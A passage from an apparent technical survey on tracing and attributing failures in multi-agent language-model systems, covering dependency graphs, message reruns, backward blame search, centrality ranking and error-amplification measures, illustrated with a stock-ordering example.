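Without such labels, a graph can still be tested by whether it helps to predict which runs fail, but it can pass that test even if its arrows connect the wrong steps. Zhao took graphs from six collections of coding, database and web tasks and scrambled which earlier steps each step depended on, keeping the number of them the same. In all six collections, the scrambled graphs predicted failure about as well as the real ones. Zhao tested one kind of predictor, which used four summary measures of each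 graph, so the result doesn't show that the real graphs' arrows were wrong.

### Matching copied values and references

A program can also draw an arrow when a number, name or identifier from one output reappears in a later one. This takes little compute, is repeatable, and works well for unusual strings such as an order number. *SIRCA* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) combines several such signals into a score for each pair of steps. A file that one step wrote and the other later read adds 0.35, and a shared file or tool name adds 0.25. Overlapping words add up to 0.30, and shared numbers up to 0.15. Neighbouring steps also get 0.10, although adjacency is not evidence that one step used the other's output.

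The stock example is hard for exact matching. The retriever's "12,400 units" becomes "31 weeks" in one analysis and "11,200 units" in the other, and the critic mentions no number. Exact matching would miss both arrows out of the retriever's step, where the error began. It would probably link the two analysts to each other if both repeated the sales figure of 400 a week. Agents that calculate, translate or summarise leave few exact copies, so a missing match is only weak evidence that an output didn't draw on a message.

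Shared files give firmer evidence, but only of access. Zhao calls an arrow "observed" when the log records two steps touching the same resource, and adds that this doesn't prove one relied on the other. In one of his database collections, he can't tell from the log which earlier read a change was based on, so he links the change to all of them, which is dependency explosion on a smaller scale.

Jiang and colleagues also use matching to check a model's evidence. When a model judges what part a step played in a failure, it must quote the step, and a program searches the trace for the quotation. This check takes almost no compute and catches invented quotations, but it can't determine whether the quoted text had any effect.

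### Removing a message

The most direct test is to rerun one step without the message, keeping the rest of the input the same, and see whether the output changes. *Social Circuits behind Multi-agent Echo Chambers* (2026) calls this a message rerun, and measures the effect on the receiver's answer while keeping the task and the preceding conversation fixed. Rerunning one step takes much less computation than rerunning the whole system, but it shows only the message's effect on that step.

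Models often answer differently on a second try, so one rerun is not enough. Zhou and colleagues use four. Suppose a message points to some answer and the model gave that answer. Let $c$ be the number of reruns without the message that still produce it. They then classify the message as

$$\begin{cases}\text{influential} & \text{if } c \le 1,\\ \text{undecided} & \text{if } c = 2,\\ \text{not influential} & \text{if } c \ge 3.\end{cases}$$

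Four reruns are still too few to be reliable when the model is unsure. If it would give the answer half the time with or without the message, the chance of at most one match in four, and so of a false arrow, is $5/16$, or about 31%. *Safe to Omit, Worth Omitting?* (2026) gave the receiving model an irrelevant message, taken from a different question, and found that the answers that changed were mostly ones about which the model was unsure.

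Removing a message also changes the length and shape of the input, and that alone can alter an output. *SwarmSafe-Delta* (2026) therefore compares three conditions: the original message, no message, and a neutral message in the same format. If the neutral message has the same effect as the original, the content didn't matter. The sender's name should stay in place too. Batra and colleagues swapped the labels on a model's own earlier answer and another agent's answer, without changing the text, and the model shifted clearly towards the answer labelled as its own.

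Redundancy is a harder problem. The writer in the stock example receives the first analyst's forecast and the critic's report, and both suggest that stock is ample. If either one is removed, the writer still advises against ordering, so testing them one at a time makes both appear unused, although the writer had no other basis for its advice. Removing both would reveal the dependence, but testing every combination soon becomes impossible, because two messages have four combinations and 49 have more than 500 trillion. One also cannot simply add up the separate effects. When Batra and colleagues showed models only the answer in another agent's message, or only the reasoning, the sum of the two effects matched the effect of the whole message in one model, fell short of it in another and exceeded it in a third.

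Replacing a message can reveal that an output drew on it even when removing it does not. If the first analyst's message instead said that stock would last 3.1 weeks, it would contradict the critic, and a careful writer would check. Replacement is also closer to the definition of a use edge, which depends on whether a *different* message could have changed the output. However, someone has to choose the replacement, and a startling one may change the output of an agent that had largely ignored the original.

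Testing all 1,225 arrows of the 50-step run with four reruns each would take 4,900 model calls, against 50 for the run itself. One saving is to keep the original output $Y$ and calculate how probable the model finds it with and without the message. *AttriBoT*, a method described in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026), approximates the score

$$s_i = \log p(Y \mid \text{full input}) - \log p(Y \mid \text{input without message } i).$$

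A message that raises the probability of the output from 0.6 to 0.9 scores 0.41, while four reruns might well show no change. Computing this score requires access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial providers don't offer. Deciding which messages count as used also requires a threshold. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* divides each positive score by the sum of the positive scores, and counts a passage as used if its share is at least average. The largest share is always at least average, so if any score is positive, at least one passage counts as used, however small its effect.

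Another way to reduce reruns is to train a model to predict the effect of a removal. *TRACER* (2026) does this for a single agent whose software shortens the output of its tools, predicting how keeping a tool's output in full would change later costs. Compared with real pairs of reruns, its predictions had the right direction in 84% of cases, and their rank correlation with the measured effects was 0.66, where 1 would be a perfect match. *AgentSoV* also avoids reruns by fitting a linear model to past runs, setting one input to zero and calculating the change downstream. Such estimates are good enough to decide which arrows to test first, but too rough to settle whether a particular message misled a particular agent.

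It makes sense to keep all exposure edges, rank them by matching and inference, and save reruns for the few that the diagnosis depends on.

### Influence, support and misreading

A use edge shows that a message influenced an output, but the message may not have given good reason for it. Wang and colleagues note in their survey of agent provenance that a false entry in memory can cause an action without supporting it. A message can also fully justify an answer without influencing it, if the agent would have given that answer anyway. *ProvenAI* (2026), a system for tracing the sources of generated answers, therefore measures separately whether an answer is correct, whether it cites the right documents, and whether removing a document changes the answer.

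Influence alone shows where an error could have travelled, but not where it entered. The retriever misread a true report (*misreading*), while the first analyst faithfully used a false message (*corruption*). Both cases produce the same kind of arrow in the graph, and removing a message doesn't distinguish them, because the retriever depended on the report just as the analyst depended on the retriever. Perfect citations wouldn't help either, since the retriever would correctly cite the report it misread.

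Separating the two requires comparing the contents at both ends of the arrow. The receiver is at fault if the message was true and the output doesn't follow from it. If the message was false and the output does follow, the search moves upstream. Both faults can occur at once, for example if the warehouse had miscounted and the retriever then misread the count. Liao and colleagues have a model make this comparison along the graph, marking where a deviation is introduced, passed on, transformed or corrected. These judgements about content can be wrong even if every arrow is right.

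### Warnings that leave no arrow

Some errors occur because an agent leaves out information. Suppose the warehouse report correctly lists 12,400 units, with a note that 11,160 of them are faulty, and the retriever passes on the total without the note. Only 1,240 units are usable, so the advice not to order is still wrong, even though every figure the agents exchanged is correct. The graph has no node or arrows for the note that would have prevented the mistake.

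A warning can also get lost later. If the retriever sends it but the software cuts it from the analysts' input, the warning has a node but no exposure edge to them. If the analysts receive it and ignore it, there is an exposure edge but no use edge. A graph reduced to its use edges would then hide the fault. A removal test would correctly find that the warning made no difference, but it should have. This is another reason to keep the exposure edges after finding the use edges.

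Program slicing has the same gap. Korel and Laski's sorting program received two numbers already in ascending order. Suppose it was meant to sort in descending order and its comparison is reversed. Because the faulty comparison prevented a necessary swap, the slice contains neither the swap nor the comparison, and a programmer who reads only the slice won't find the bug.

*Relevant slicing*, which software researchers developed in the 1990s, adds such decisions back. It includes a decision if taking the other branch could have changed the value in question. Here, the other branch leads to the swap, so the comparison belongs in the relevant slice. This makes the slice larger, because many decisions could have changed the value, and most of them were correct.

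The same idea works when ordinary code controls the agents' run. If the code sends the work back to the analysts whenever the critic reports a conflict, then a report of no conflict is the reason nobody checked the figures again. An engineer can add an arrow from the critic's report to the decision not to send the work back, and mark the skipped second check.

It is harder to apply to what agents write, because a program lists its alternative branches, while an agent could have sent any number of warnings at any step. Jiang and colleagues have a model propose "missing action" nodes for necessary things an agent failed to do, and link them to the steps they would have affected. Liao and colleagues add simple checks for required actions that agents left out. Both need some standard of what was required, and a model that has been told how the run failed can easily make up a duty that no agent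 had. A written rule avoids this. If the retriever's instructions require it to pass on every note about the condition of the stock, a program or a person can compare the report with the retriever's message and see that the note is missing.

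## Tracing backward from a failure to possible origins

Once the arrows are in place, an investigator can follow them back from the failure, as King and Chen's tool did for files and processes. Because people and models can read agents' messages, they can also check at each step whether an error was already in the input or arose at that step.

### The basic procedure

Most published methods are variations on this procedure:

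1. Choose the symptom, the step whose output shows the failure.
2. Collect its *ancestors*, meaning every step from which a chain of arrows leads to it.
3. At the symptom and at each ancestor, compare the inputs with the output, and note whether an error entered there, passed through, changed or disappeared.
4. Decide which of the steps where an error entered is responsible for the failure.

The symptom is not always obvious, because a run may end with a status message or simply stop. Liao and colleagues first have a model derive the conditions for success from the task alone, so that the failed run can't influence those conditions. They then search the last five steps for the latest one in which an agent directly answers the task. If the run reached its maximum length without an answer, they take its last step. In the stock example, this search gives step 5, the writer's advice.

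For the second stage, *AGENTTRACE* (Wang, 2026) uses a breadth-first search that adds ancestors in rounds. The search starts with step 5 and adds steps 2 and 4, which have arrows into it. The next round adds steps 1 and 3, which have arrows into those two. No other steps lead into any of these, so the search ends. Wang also limits the number of rounds, which saves work on long runs but can exclude the origin. With a limit of one round, the search would return only steps 2, 4 and 5.

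Here the ancestors make up the whole of the rest of the run, so collecting them rules nothing out and the comparison has to do all the work. Liao and colleagues use four labels for it:

| The step received | It produced | Label |
|---|---|---|
| No error | An error | Introduced |
| An error | The same error, or something that follows from it | Propagated |
| An error | A different error that doesn't follow from it | Transformed |
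| An error | No error | Corrected |

For the stock example, the comparison gives:

| Step | Received | Output | Does it follow? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, writer | 31 weeks of stock; two analyses agree | Do not order now | Yes | Propagated |
| 4, critic | 31 weeks of stock; 11,200 units left | Two analyses agree that stock is ample | Yes | Propagated |
| 3, second analyst | 12,400 units | 11,200 units left after three weeks | Yes, 12,400 − 3 × 400 = 11,200 | Propagated |
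| 2, first analyst | 12,400 units | 31 weeks of stock | Yes, 12,400 ÷ 400 = 31 | Propagated |
| 1, retriever | A report listing 1,240 units | 12,400 units | No | Introduced |

The search has found the origin. It hasn't found the amplifier, because the critic gets the same label as the two analysts.

Each label also has to apply to an error rather than a whole step. In the modified example, the second analyst's step propagated the misread stock figure and introduced the wrong delivery time. An investigator who allows only one label per step will record only one of these errors.

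### A standard for judging each step

The retriever's output was easy to judge because the warehouse report was available. Plans, summaries and choices of source are harder to judge because usually nobody has written down what the right intermediate result would have been.

One solution is to have a model write it down afterwards. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) do this in *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* with a method called CHIEF. It divides the run into subtasks and has a model state each one's goal, its preconditions, the evidence to check and the criteria for accepting the result. CHIEF then checks the subtasks from last to first. Where a result doesn't meet its criteria, it examines the agents involved and then their individual steps. In the stock example, the criterion for the first subtask might be that the figure matches the warehouse report, and the retriever's output would fail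 it.

The model that writes these criteria also sees part of the failed run, so it may build the run's mistaken assumptions into them. Once everyone has accepted 12,400 units, for example, a competent analyst should forecast 31 weeks. *FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) avoids this risk by having a model describe how the task should go before it sees any intermediate step, using only the task, the agents' roles, the available tools and the wrong final answer. The description can also be wrong, for instance if it omits a legitimate route that the agents found. *FALAT* therefore uses the risks listed in the description only to decide where to look, not as evidence of an error.

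### When to move the blame upstream

At each step with a wrong output, the investigator has to decide whether to stop there or move on to one of its sources. In CHIEF, an error at step $x$ is local if no earlier step explains it. In symbols, let

$$S(x) = \{x' \text{ before } x : \text{a fault in } x' \text{ explains the error at } x\}.$$

If $S(x)$ is empty, the blame stays with $x$. Otherwise the method excludes $x$ and looks upstream. In the stock example, $S(2)$ contains step 1 and $S(1)$ is empty, so the blame moves from the first analyst to the retriever and stays there. But in the modified example, the rule can exclude step 3, which was the decisive error. The retriever's misreading explains part of what is wrong with the second analyst's output, so a model that treats the output as containing a single error would exclude that step.

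*Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that checks each backward move against the original log. A model first annotates every arrow with what the later step inherited from the earlier one and how that went wrong in the later step. An agent then starts at a suspicious step and follows the arrows back. It may move the blame to an arrow's source only if the log shows the error described on the arrow in the current step's output. It stops when no incoming arrow explains the failure. Without the log check, the agent could easily end up blaming the first plan or the first search, because almost everything in a run builds on them in some way.

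Tracing backward from a failure requires examining few steps, but one wrong judgement can end the search at a step that only passed the error along. Liao and colleagues use the backward search only to collect steps, then have a model label all of them in chronological order. The model has to process more text, but it can identify where each error enters and whether a later step corrects it.

Stricter rules for drawing arrows can also interrupt the walk. *DCFA*, a method by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), draws an arrow from one step to a later one only if the earlier step was both necessary for the later one to happen and sufficient to bring it about. In the stock example, neither message to the writer is necessary on its own, so both arrows into step 5 disappear. An arrow straight from the retriever to the writer would probably pass both tests, because everything the writer received goes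 back to that one misreading. An investigator would then find the origin of the error but not the messages that carried it to the writer.

Some disagreements about blame are really about what an agent was supposed to do. Suppose the first analyst could have opened the warehouse report and didn't. Was the analyst a carrier, or at fault for not checking? Guo and colleagues treat each transfer of information as an implicit contract, under which the receiver should preserve the meaning of its source, respect the task's requirements and not present uncertain information as fact. For each step, they select at most two likely sources and have a model choose one of nine labels for how the step used each:

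- **No finding:** the step used the source faithfully, didn't use it, or left too little evidence to tell.
- **Breach:** it adopted the information without checking, used information that didn't apply, misinterpreted it, or made a correction that introduced a new error.
- **Inherited or repaired:** it passed on an existing error, or corrected one without adding another.

Under these labels, the analyst's step can be a breach even if its arithmetic is perfect, because the analyst adopted the figure without checking it. A company that wants its analysts to check figures should say so in their instructions, or a model will have to guess whether they had that duty. In Guo and colleagues' method, the final judgement is based on every step in the run, including steps without any finding, so the labels alone don't settle the matter.

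A corrected error should be dropped from the search, but only if the correction reached every copy. Suppose the critic looks at the warehouse report, notices the figure of 1,240 and warns the writer that stock is low. The warning blocks the routes 1→2→4→5 and 1→3→4→5 but leaves 1→2→5 open, so a writer who trusts the first analyst will still advise waiting. Rafi and colleagues drop an earlier error only if its effects don't spread past the correction, so they would keep the retriever as a candidate. CHIEF assigns no responsibility for an error if a later step brings the run back to a state that meets the criteria. Taken literally, this rule would clear the retriever as soon as the critic got the figure right.

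### Ranking steps by their place in the graph

A long run can have dozens of ancestors, and some methods rank them before examining them. In *GraphTracer*, Zhang and colleagues give each ancestor $v$ the score

$$\text{Impact}(v) = \alpha \cdot \deg^+(v) + (1-\alpha) \cdot \text{Betweenness}(v).$$

Here $\deg^+(v)$, the *out-degree*, is the number of arrows leaving $v$. *Betweenness* is the number of paths through $v$ that lead from a source (a node with no incoming arrows) to the failure. The weight $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. In the stock example, step 1 is the only source, and three paths lead from it to step 5. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the scores depend on whether a path counts as passing through its own endpoints:

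| Step | Out-degree | Paths, without endpoints | Score | Paths, with endpoints | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, retriever (origin) | 2 | 0 | 1.0 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 2, first analyst (carrier) | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 3, second analyst (carrier) | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 4, critic (amplifier) | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 |

Under the usual definition of betweenness, which excludes endpoints, the first analyst, which only did correct arithmetic on a wrong number, ranks first and the retriever ties for last. If endpoints count, the retriever ranks first.

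Logging choices can also change the ranking, even when the retriever's behaviour is the same. If the warehouse report has its own node, with an arrow to step 1, the retriever is no longer an endpoint and scores 2.5 either way.

The score also doesn't depend on the content of the messages. Suppose the retriever had read the report correctly and the second analyst had made the only mistake. The arrows and scores would be the same, and the step at fault would have the lowest score or tie for it. Centrality measures how widely an error at a step could spread, not whether that step made one. Consistent with this, *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that on runs with planted errors, rankers that used only the graph's structure did worse than trained rankers that read the text.

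Zhang and colleagues use the score only to rank the candidates, then simulate correcting each one. A poor ranking therefore adds some unnecessary checks, but the investigator misses the origin only by stopping before reaching it.

AgentTrace relies more heavily on ranking because it uses no language model during diagnosis. Its graph has three kinds of arrow. Sequence arrows join consecutive actions of the same agent, communication arrows join the sending of a message to its receipt, and data arrows join a step that produced a value to one that used it. Only the data arrows resemble use edges, and they make up 12% of the arrows in Wang's test graphs. Sequence arrows make up 61% and, like Lamport's relation, link an agent's earlier turns to its later ones whether or not the later turns used anything from the earlier ones.

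The score is a weighted sum of five groups of features. Position in the run has a weight of 0.70 and graph structure 0.20. Words such as "error" or "maybe", changes of agent and stated confidence share the remaining 0.10. Weighting position so heavily assumes that faults usually occur in the same part of a run. Wang defends this by arguing that early planning decisions constrain everything after them. That is plausible, but 60% of the faults in Wang's synthetic runs are also at step 2 or 3, so a method tuned on such runs will favor those steps.

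The published formula doesn't implement this bet. It averages four position features with equal weight, and two of them, a step's position counted from the start and from the end, always add up to the same total. In a run where each step depends only on the one before, the other two (distance from the failure and depth in the graph) also add up to a constant, so every step gets the same position score. The program that Wang tested presumably combines the features differently.

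### Searching outward from suspicious steps

An investigator can also begin with the steps that look wrong and use the arrows to sort them. Rafi and colleagues collect steps that depart from the expected course of the task, or where an agent's reasoning, action and result don't fit together. For each pair of such steps, a model then chooses one of six labels:

| Label | Relation of the later step to the earlier one | Effect on the search |
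|---|---|---|
| follow_up | Builds on it | If the earlier step was wrong, the blame moves back to it |
| redundancy | Repeats or rechecks it without adding anything | Drop the repetition, unless it adds its own error |
| no_influence | Doesn't use it | No blame passes between them |
| error_shift | Introduces a new error, or turns the old one into a different one | Keep the later step as a possible origin |
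| correction | Repairs it | Drop the earlier step if its effects end there |
| dead_end | No later step uses the earlier one's output | Drop the earlier step, unless other evidence links it to the failure |

In the stock example, both analysts are labeled *follow_up* and lead back to the retriever. The critic could well be labeled *redundancy*, because it restates the analysts' findings and adds no evidence. Dropping the critic does no harm if the aim is only to find the origin. But the critic made the advice look well supported, and an engineer who wants to prevent similar failures needs to know that.

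Rafi and colleagues keep the three strongest candidates. For each, a model judges whether the step introduced the error itself and whether correcting it would have been enough to prevent the failure. They select the earliest candidate that passes both tests. Because a model tends to stick with a plausible answer once it has chosen one, it must then argue for and against the selected step and up to two steps on either side, and may switch to one of those.

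*DeFA* also starts with suspicious steps and traces each one back to its sources and forward to its later effects. Steps found during tracing become candidates too. A model then compares the candidates, partly by judging whether the agent could have acted correctly at that point. The first analyst in the stock example couldn't have, because the retriever's 12,400 was the only figure it had.

A real case in *DeFA* shows why the first node on a path need not be at fault. The task was to count the films that appear in two top-ten rankings. At step 12, a web-browsing agent retrieved a table with one of the rankings. At step 16, an assistant compared the two rankings, and step 19 gave the answer as five, when the correct answer was six. The table from step 12 was correct. It listed *Demon Slayer* in tenth place and *Wonder Woman 1984* just below, but the assistant counted *Wonder Woman 1984* in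 the top ten instead of *Demon Slayer*. The decisive error is therefore at step 16, where the benchmark's annotators also placed it. An investigator who followed the path 12→16→19 back to its first node would wrongly blame the browsing agent.

The impact score from *GraphTracer* doesn't reliably identify the origin. On this path, with $\alpha = 0.5$, steps 12 and 16 tie at 1.0 if endpoints count. If they don't, step 16 correctly ranks first, by 1.0 to 0.5. But excluding endpoints failed in the stock example, where counting them ranked the origin first. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the underlying problem, noting that a step with correct inputs can still be the root cause if it introduced the error while reasoning about them.

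### Loops in which nobody is wrong

Some runs fail without any false statement to trace. Suppose the critic asks the first analyst for the supplier's delivery time, and the analyst replies with the sales figures. The critic keeps sending the same request and getting the same reply until the run reaches its maximum length. Unrolling the loop gives a long chain of steps, but comparing their inputs with their outputs reveals no false figure, and the last step is no more at fault than the earlier ones.

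Liao and colleagues therefore look for loops separately. A model compares the aims, actions and results of repeated rounds, and groups those that pursue the same unresolved goal without progress. Within each group, it looks for the earliest step that started the repetition or kept it going. This step may be an unclear instruction, a failure to follow a clear one, or a failure to try something else after several attempts. A model then considers at most two candidates from the loops and at most two from the ordinary error search, and judges, without rerunning anything, which of them would have prevented the failure if corrected.

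CHIEF has a rule for dividing the blame between the agent that plans and the one that carries out the plan. The planner is responsible if it keeps giving essentially the same instruction despite repeated errors. If it tries sensible alternatives and the other agent fails at each of them, the blame falls on the other agent. Under this rule, the critic would be responsible for the loop about delivery times, because it never changed its request. Liao and colleagues' method might instead pick the analyst's first irrelevant reply, because the request was clear and the analyst didn't follow it. Both answers are defensible, and they lead to different repairs.

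### More than one error

The methods described so far name a single step, which is a problem when a run contains two errors and either alone would have spoiled the result. Suppose the writer's advice must contain a date and a quantity, and separate mistakes have made both wrong. Correcting only one mistake still leaves the advice wrong, so by the usual definition the run has no decisive error.

*DCFA* extends the definition to cases where no single correction is enough. The decisive error is then the step whose correction reduces the failure the most. This always gives an answer, but it requires a measure of how bad a failure is. *DCFA* uses the similarity in meaning between the simulated result and the correct answer, so an investigator must know the correct answer. Similarity may also be a poor measure of how bad a failure is. "Order 1,200 units today" and "Order 1,200 units next month"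 are close in meaning, but the company would run out of stock if it followed the second.

Hou, Pitre and colleagues (2026), in *EDGE*, drop the restriction and try to find every error in a run. Their graph is of a different kind from the others. Its nodes are categories of error, its arrows come from many annotated runs, and it contains no messages. An arrow from category $A$ to category $B$ requires that $A$ usually comes first in runs that contain both, and that $B$ is more common in runs with $A$ than in runs without it. The weight of the arrow is

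$$w = \sqrt{\text{Prec}(A,B) \cdot \left[P(B \mid A) - P(B \mid \text{not } A)\right]},$$

where $\text{Prec}(A,B)$ is the share of runs containing both in which $A$ came first, leaving out ties. For example, suppose misread data comes before a wrong calculation in 80% of the runs that contain both. Half of the runs with misread data contain a wrong calculation, against a fifth of the other runs. The weight is then $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.3} \approx 0.49$.

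A model first lists the errors it sees in a run, then uses the graph to decide which others to look for. For example, if it has found misread data but no wrong calculation, it rereads the run for a wrong calculation when the combined weight of the arrows pointing to that type of error is high enough. This can find errors that a single reading would miss, but an investigator still needs the message dependency graph to see which message carried an error from one step to the next.

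The weights also don't show that one error causes another, because a hard task may cause both. Hou and colleagues test some of the arrows by having a model repair the earlier error and continue the run, then checking whether the later error disappears. They keep all the original tool results, so the test covers only effects that pass through the agents' reasoning. If a misread product name led an agent to look up the wrong product, the repaired run would still receive the wrong product's data.

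## Measuring how an error grows or shrinks along its paths

A backward search can show that the retriever's misreading reached the writer along three routes, but not how much each route mattered. An engineer deciding which link to cut or which agent to check needs to measure how much the error grew or shrank along each route.

Researchers call growth *amplification*, but they measure four different things:

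| What grows | Typical measure | In the stock example |
|---|---|---|
| The error itself | The difference between a message and the same message in a clean run | A wrong number turns into wrong advice |
| Its reach | The share of agents that hold the false claim | One agent holds it after step 1, and all five after step 5 |
| Confidence in it | The share of false claims, weighted by confidence | The critic reports that two analyses agree |
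| The chance of failure | The team's failure rate divided by a single agent's | The company runs out of stock more often than it would with one agent |

*From Spark to Fire* (2026), for example, follows the share of agents that hold an error. Jamshidi (2026), in *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, also weights false claims by confidence. If an agent makes claim $k$ with confidence $c_k$, and $h_k$ is 1 for a false and unsupported claim and 0 otherwise, the weighted rate is

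$$\frac{\sum_k c_k h_k}{\sum_k c_k}.$$

Suppose the writer makes four claims, each with confidence 0.6, and one of them is false. The rate is $0.6/2.4 = 0.25$. If the writer's confidence in the false claim rises to 0.9, the rate becomes $0.9/2.7 \approx 0.33$, although the writer has made no more false claims.

These measures can also move in opposite directions. If the writer copies the forecast of 31 weeks but adds that nobody has checked it, the error reaches one more agent while confidence in it drops.

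### Adding up the paths

Yu and colleagues' method, REPA, measures the size of the error itself. They run a team twice on the same question with the same settings, once normally and once with a planted error. A language model judge compares each agent's input between the two runs, and does the same for its output. It scores each difference from 0 to 1 on four scales, or *channels*: factual errors, hallucination (invented or unsupported content), faithfulness to sources and relevance to the task. The normal run may be wrong, so these scores measure the distance from what the team would otherwise have produced, not from the truth.

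From the scores, Yu and colleagues estimate two maps for each step. The input map $A$ predicts how much the step's whole input changes when the messages it receives change. The response map $M$ predicts how much the output changes when the input does. Multiplying them gives the gain of the link from step $u$ to step $v$:

$$W_{vu} = M_v A_v^{[u]},$$

where $A_v^{[u]}$ is the part of the input map that belongs to messages from $u$. With four channels, each map is a matrix, because a factual error in the input may also make the output irrelevant. With one channel, each is a single number.

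Keeping the maps separate helps to decide what to repair. A high $A$ suggests a problem in how the software assembles the input, and a high $M$ suggests that an agent adopts whatever it reads. But $M$ applies to the input as a whole, so if the writer reads both messages in full and trusts the critic more, neither map captures that preference, and it becomes part of the prediction error.

Here is a one-channel version of the stock example with invented link gains: 0.8 for 1→2, 0.9 for 1→3, 0.7 for 2→4, 0.7 for 3→4, 0.4 for 2→5 and 0.9 for 4→5. Every link shrinks the error that passes along it. The contribution of a path is the product of its link gains:

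| Path | Contribution |
|---|---|
| 1→2→5 | 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.320 |
| 1→2→4→5 | 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.504 |
| 1→3→4→5 | 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.567 |
| All three | 1.391 |

The error is 39% larger at the writer than at the retriever, although no link has a gain above 1. It grows at the junctions, where errors from different paths add together. The critic receives errors of 0.8 and 0.9 and passes on 0.7 of each, so its output has an error of 0.56 + 0.63 = 1.19. The writer then adds 0.9 × 1.19 from the critic to 0.4 × 0.8 from the first analyst, for a total of about 1.39. An engineer who tested the agents separately, with one wrong message at a time, would conclude that all of them shrink errors.

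For a larger graph, Yu and colleagues collect all the link gains in one matrix $W$ and compute

$$S = \sum_{k=0}^{L} W^k,$$

where $L$ is the number of links in the longest path. For any two steps, $W^k$ adds up the contributions of all paths between them that have exactly $k$ links. In the stock example, $W^2$ contributes 0.320 and $W^3$ contributes 1.071, and all higher powers are zero because no path is longer than three links. An unrolled graph has no loops, so the sum always ends, and the calculation doesn't have to assume that errors eventually die out.

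The same matrix gives the gain from any other starting point. An error of size 1 from the first analyst reaches the writer with size 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 1.03, compared with 0.9 for one from the critic and 0.63 for one from the second analyst. A mistake by the first analyst does more damage than an equally large one by the critic because it reaches the writer along two paths. Like the centrality scores in *GraphTracer*, these gains can be used to find where an error would matter most, but not which agent made one.

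Deleting a link removes every path that uses it:

| Link removed | Gain from retriever to writer |
|---|---|
| None | 1.391 |
| 2→5 | 1.071 |
| 2→4 | 0.887 |
| 1→3 or 3→4 | 0.824 |
| 1→2 | 0.567 |
| 4→5 | 0.320 |

The link from the critic to the writer looks like the best one to cut, but the calculation assumes that the other gains stay the same, and they may not. Either message alone would have led the original writer to advise against ordering, so for such a writer, cutting the link wouldn't produce the predicted fall from 1.391 to 0.320.

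The linear form has two other limits. First, the judge's scores stop at 1, so the gain of 1.391 from retriever to writer can hold only for retriever errors of up to about 0.72. Second, all gains are zero or positive, so contributions can add up but never cancel. If a correct message often leads the writer to reject a wrong one, the fitted gain of the wrong message will be lower on average, but the correct message will have no negative path.

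### How well path sums predict and locate errors

Yu and colleagues built six kinds of team, from a simple chain to a mesh of agents that exchange messages with one another, and ran each with three Qwen models. The main questions came from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. They fitted the maps on some questions and made predictions for others from only the size of the planted error and the structure of the run.

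REPA was good at predicting which conditions would pass an error on most strongly. The rank correlation between predicted and measured gains was 0.83 to 0.85, depending on the model. A regression that predicted the final output directly from the planted error reached only 0.36 to 0.58. Predicting the size of the final error was harder. REPA was off by 0.22 to 0.24 on average, hardly better than the direct regression's 0.25 to 0.26.

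The same contrast appears across ten subject areas and question sets. The average rank correlation was 0.81, but the average error in size ranged from 0.02 for questions about DNA to 0.49 in the worst case. Path sums are therefore better for comparing the fragility of two team designs than for predicting how wrong a particular answer will be.

All these figures depend on the judge. Yu and colleagues compared the scores of DeepSeek-V4-Pro with the averaged scores of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8. On a scale where 1 means identical scores, agreement was 0.87 for factual errors and 0.60 for hallucination. This check doesn't cover the correlations of 0.83 to 0.85, which come from an older scoring procedure. That procedure also gave the judge a description of the planted error, with an instruction not to treat it as evidence. The description may still have led the judge to find the error at one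 step after another, which would make the local and final scores agree more closely than they should.

When Yu and colleagues planted an error in the input that all agents share, the teams' accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on average, depending on the model, but it fell by only 2 to 4 points when they planted the error at a single agent. We would expect this difference from adding up paths, since an error in a shared input starts a path at every agent that reads it. A shared error also leaves no agent with the correct version to contradict the others.

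To locate a fault, Yu and colleagues turn the calculation around. For each step, they measure how much worse it performed than in a healthy run, and subtract the part that its sources explain:

$$r_v = \max\Big(0,\ \Delta h_v - \sum_{u} w_{vu}\,\Delta h_u\Big).$$

Here $\Delta h_v$ is the decline at step $v$, the sum covers the steps with an arrow into $v$, and the weights $w_{vu}$ are fitted separately for this purpose.

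Suppose the retriever in the stock example returns nothing, and as a result no other agent produces anything useful. The decline is 1 at all five steps, so they tie for the largest decline. Using the link gains from above as the weights singles out the retriever, which has no sources and keeps its score of 1. The first analyst gets 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 and the second 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. The critic and the writer get 0, because their sources explain more than their whole decline.

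In the experiment, this method found the faulty agent in 77% of cases, against 43% for a method that compared only local differences. The rate of false positives fell from 23% to 5%. But the planted faults were easier to trace than most real failures. They always disabled the first agent, which then returned a placeholder, so always blaming the first agent would have found every fault. The judge only had to decide whether each output had any substance, and it counted wrong but substantive answers as healthy, which would have included the retriever's misreading in the original stock example.

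In a repair experiment with more varied locations, Yu and colleagues disabled one or two agents in each team, sometimes including the last, and had each method choose one agent whose original instructions would be restored. With REPA's choice, accuracy rose from about 0.17 to 0.31, almost the 0.32 of undamaged teams. REPA's scores also helped in deciding where to add information. Giving retrieved documents to one agent chosen by REPA raised accuracy by 19 percentage points on average over giving them to none, and used 16% more tokens. Giving the documents to every agent used far more tokens, and accuracy was similar with two of the three models and clearly better with the third.

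The main obstacle to locating a fault after a real failure is the need for a healthy run to compare with the failed one. A company that has only the failed run would first have to produce a healthy one.

### Risks that only add up, and messages that help

Other methods estimate the probability that each output is wrong instead of the size of the error, and so need no clean run for comparison. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PropUQ-MAS*, start with the risk $u_v$ that step $v$ makes a mistake of its own, estimated from signs such as the model's stated confidence or the probability it gave to its words. They combine it with the risk $r_p$ that each source $p$ is wrong and the probability $\alpha_{pv}$ that step $v$ accepts a wrong message from that source:

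$$r_v = 1 - (1-u_v)\prod_{p}\left(1-\alpha_{pv}\,r_p\right).$$

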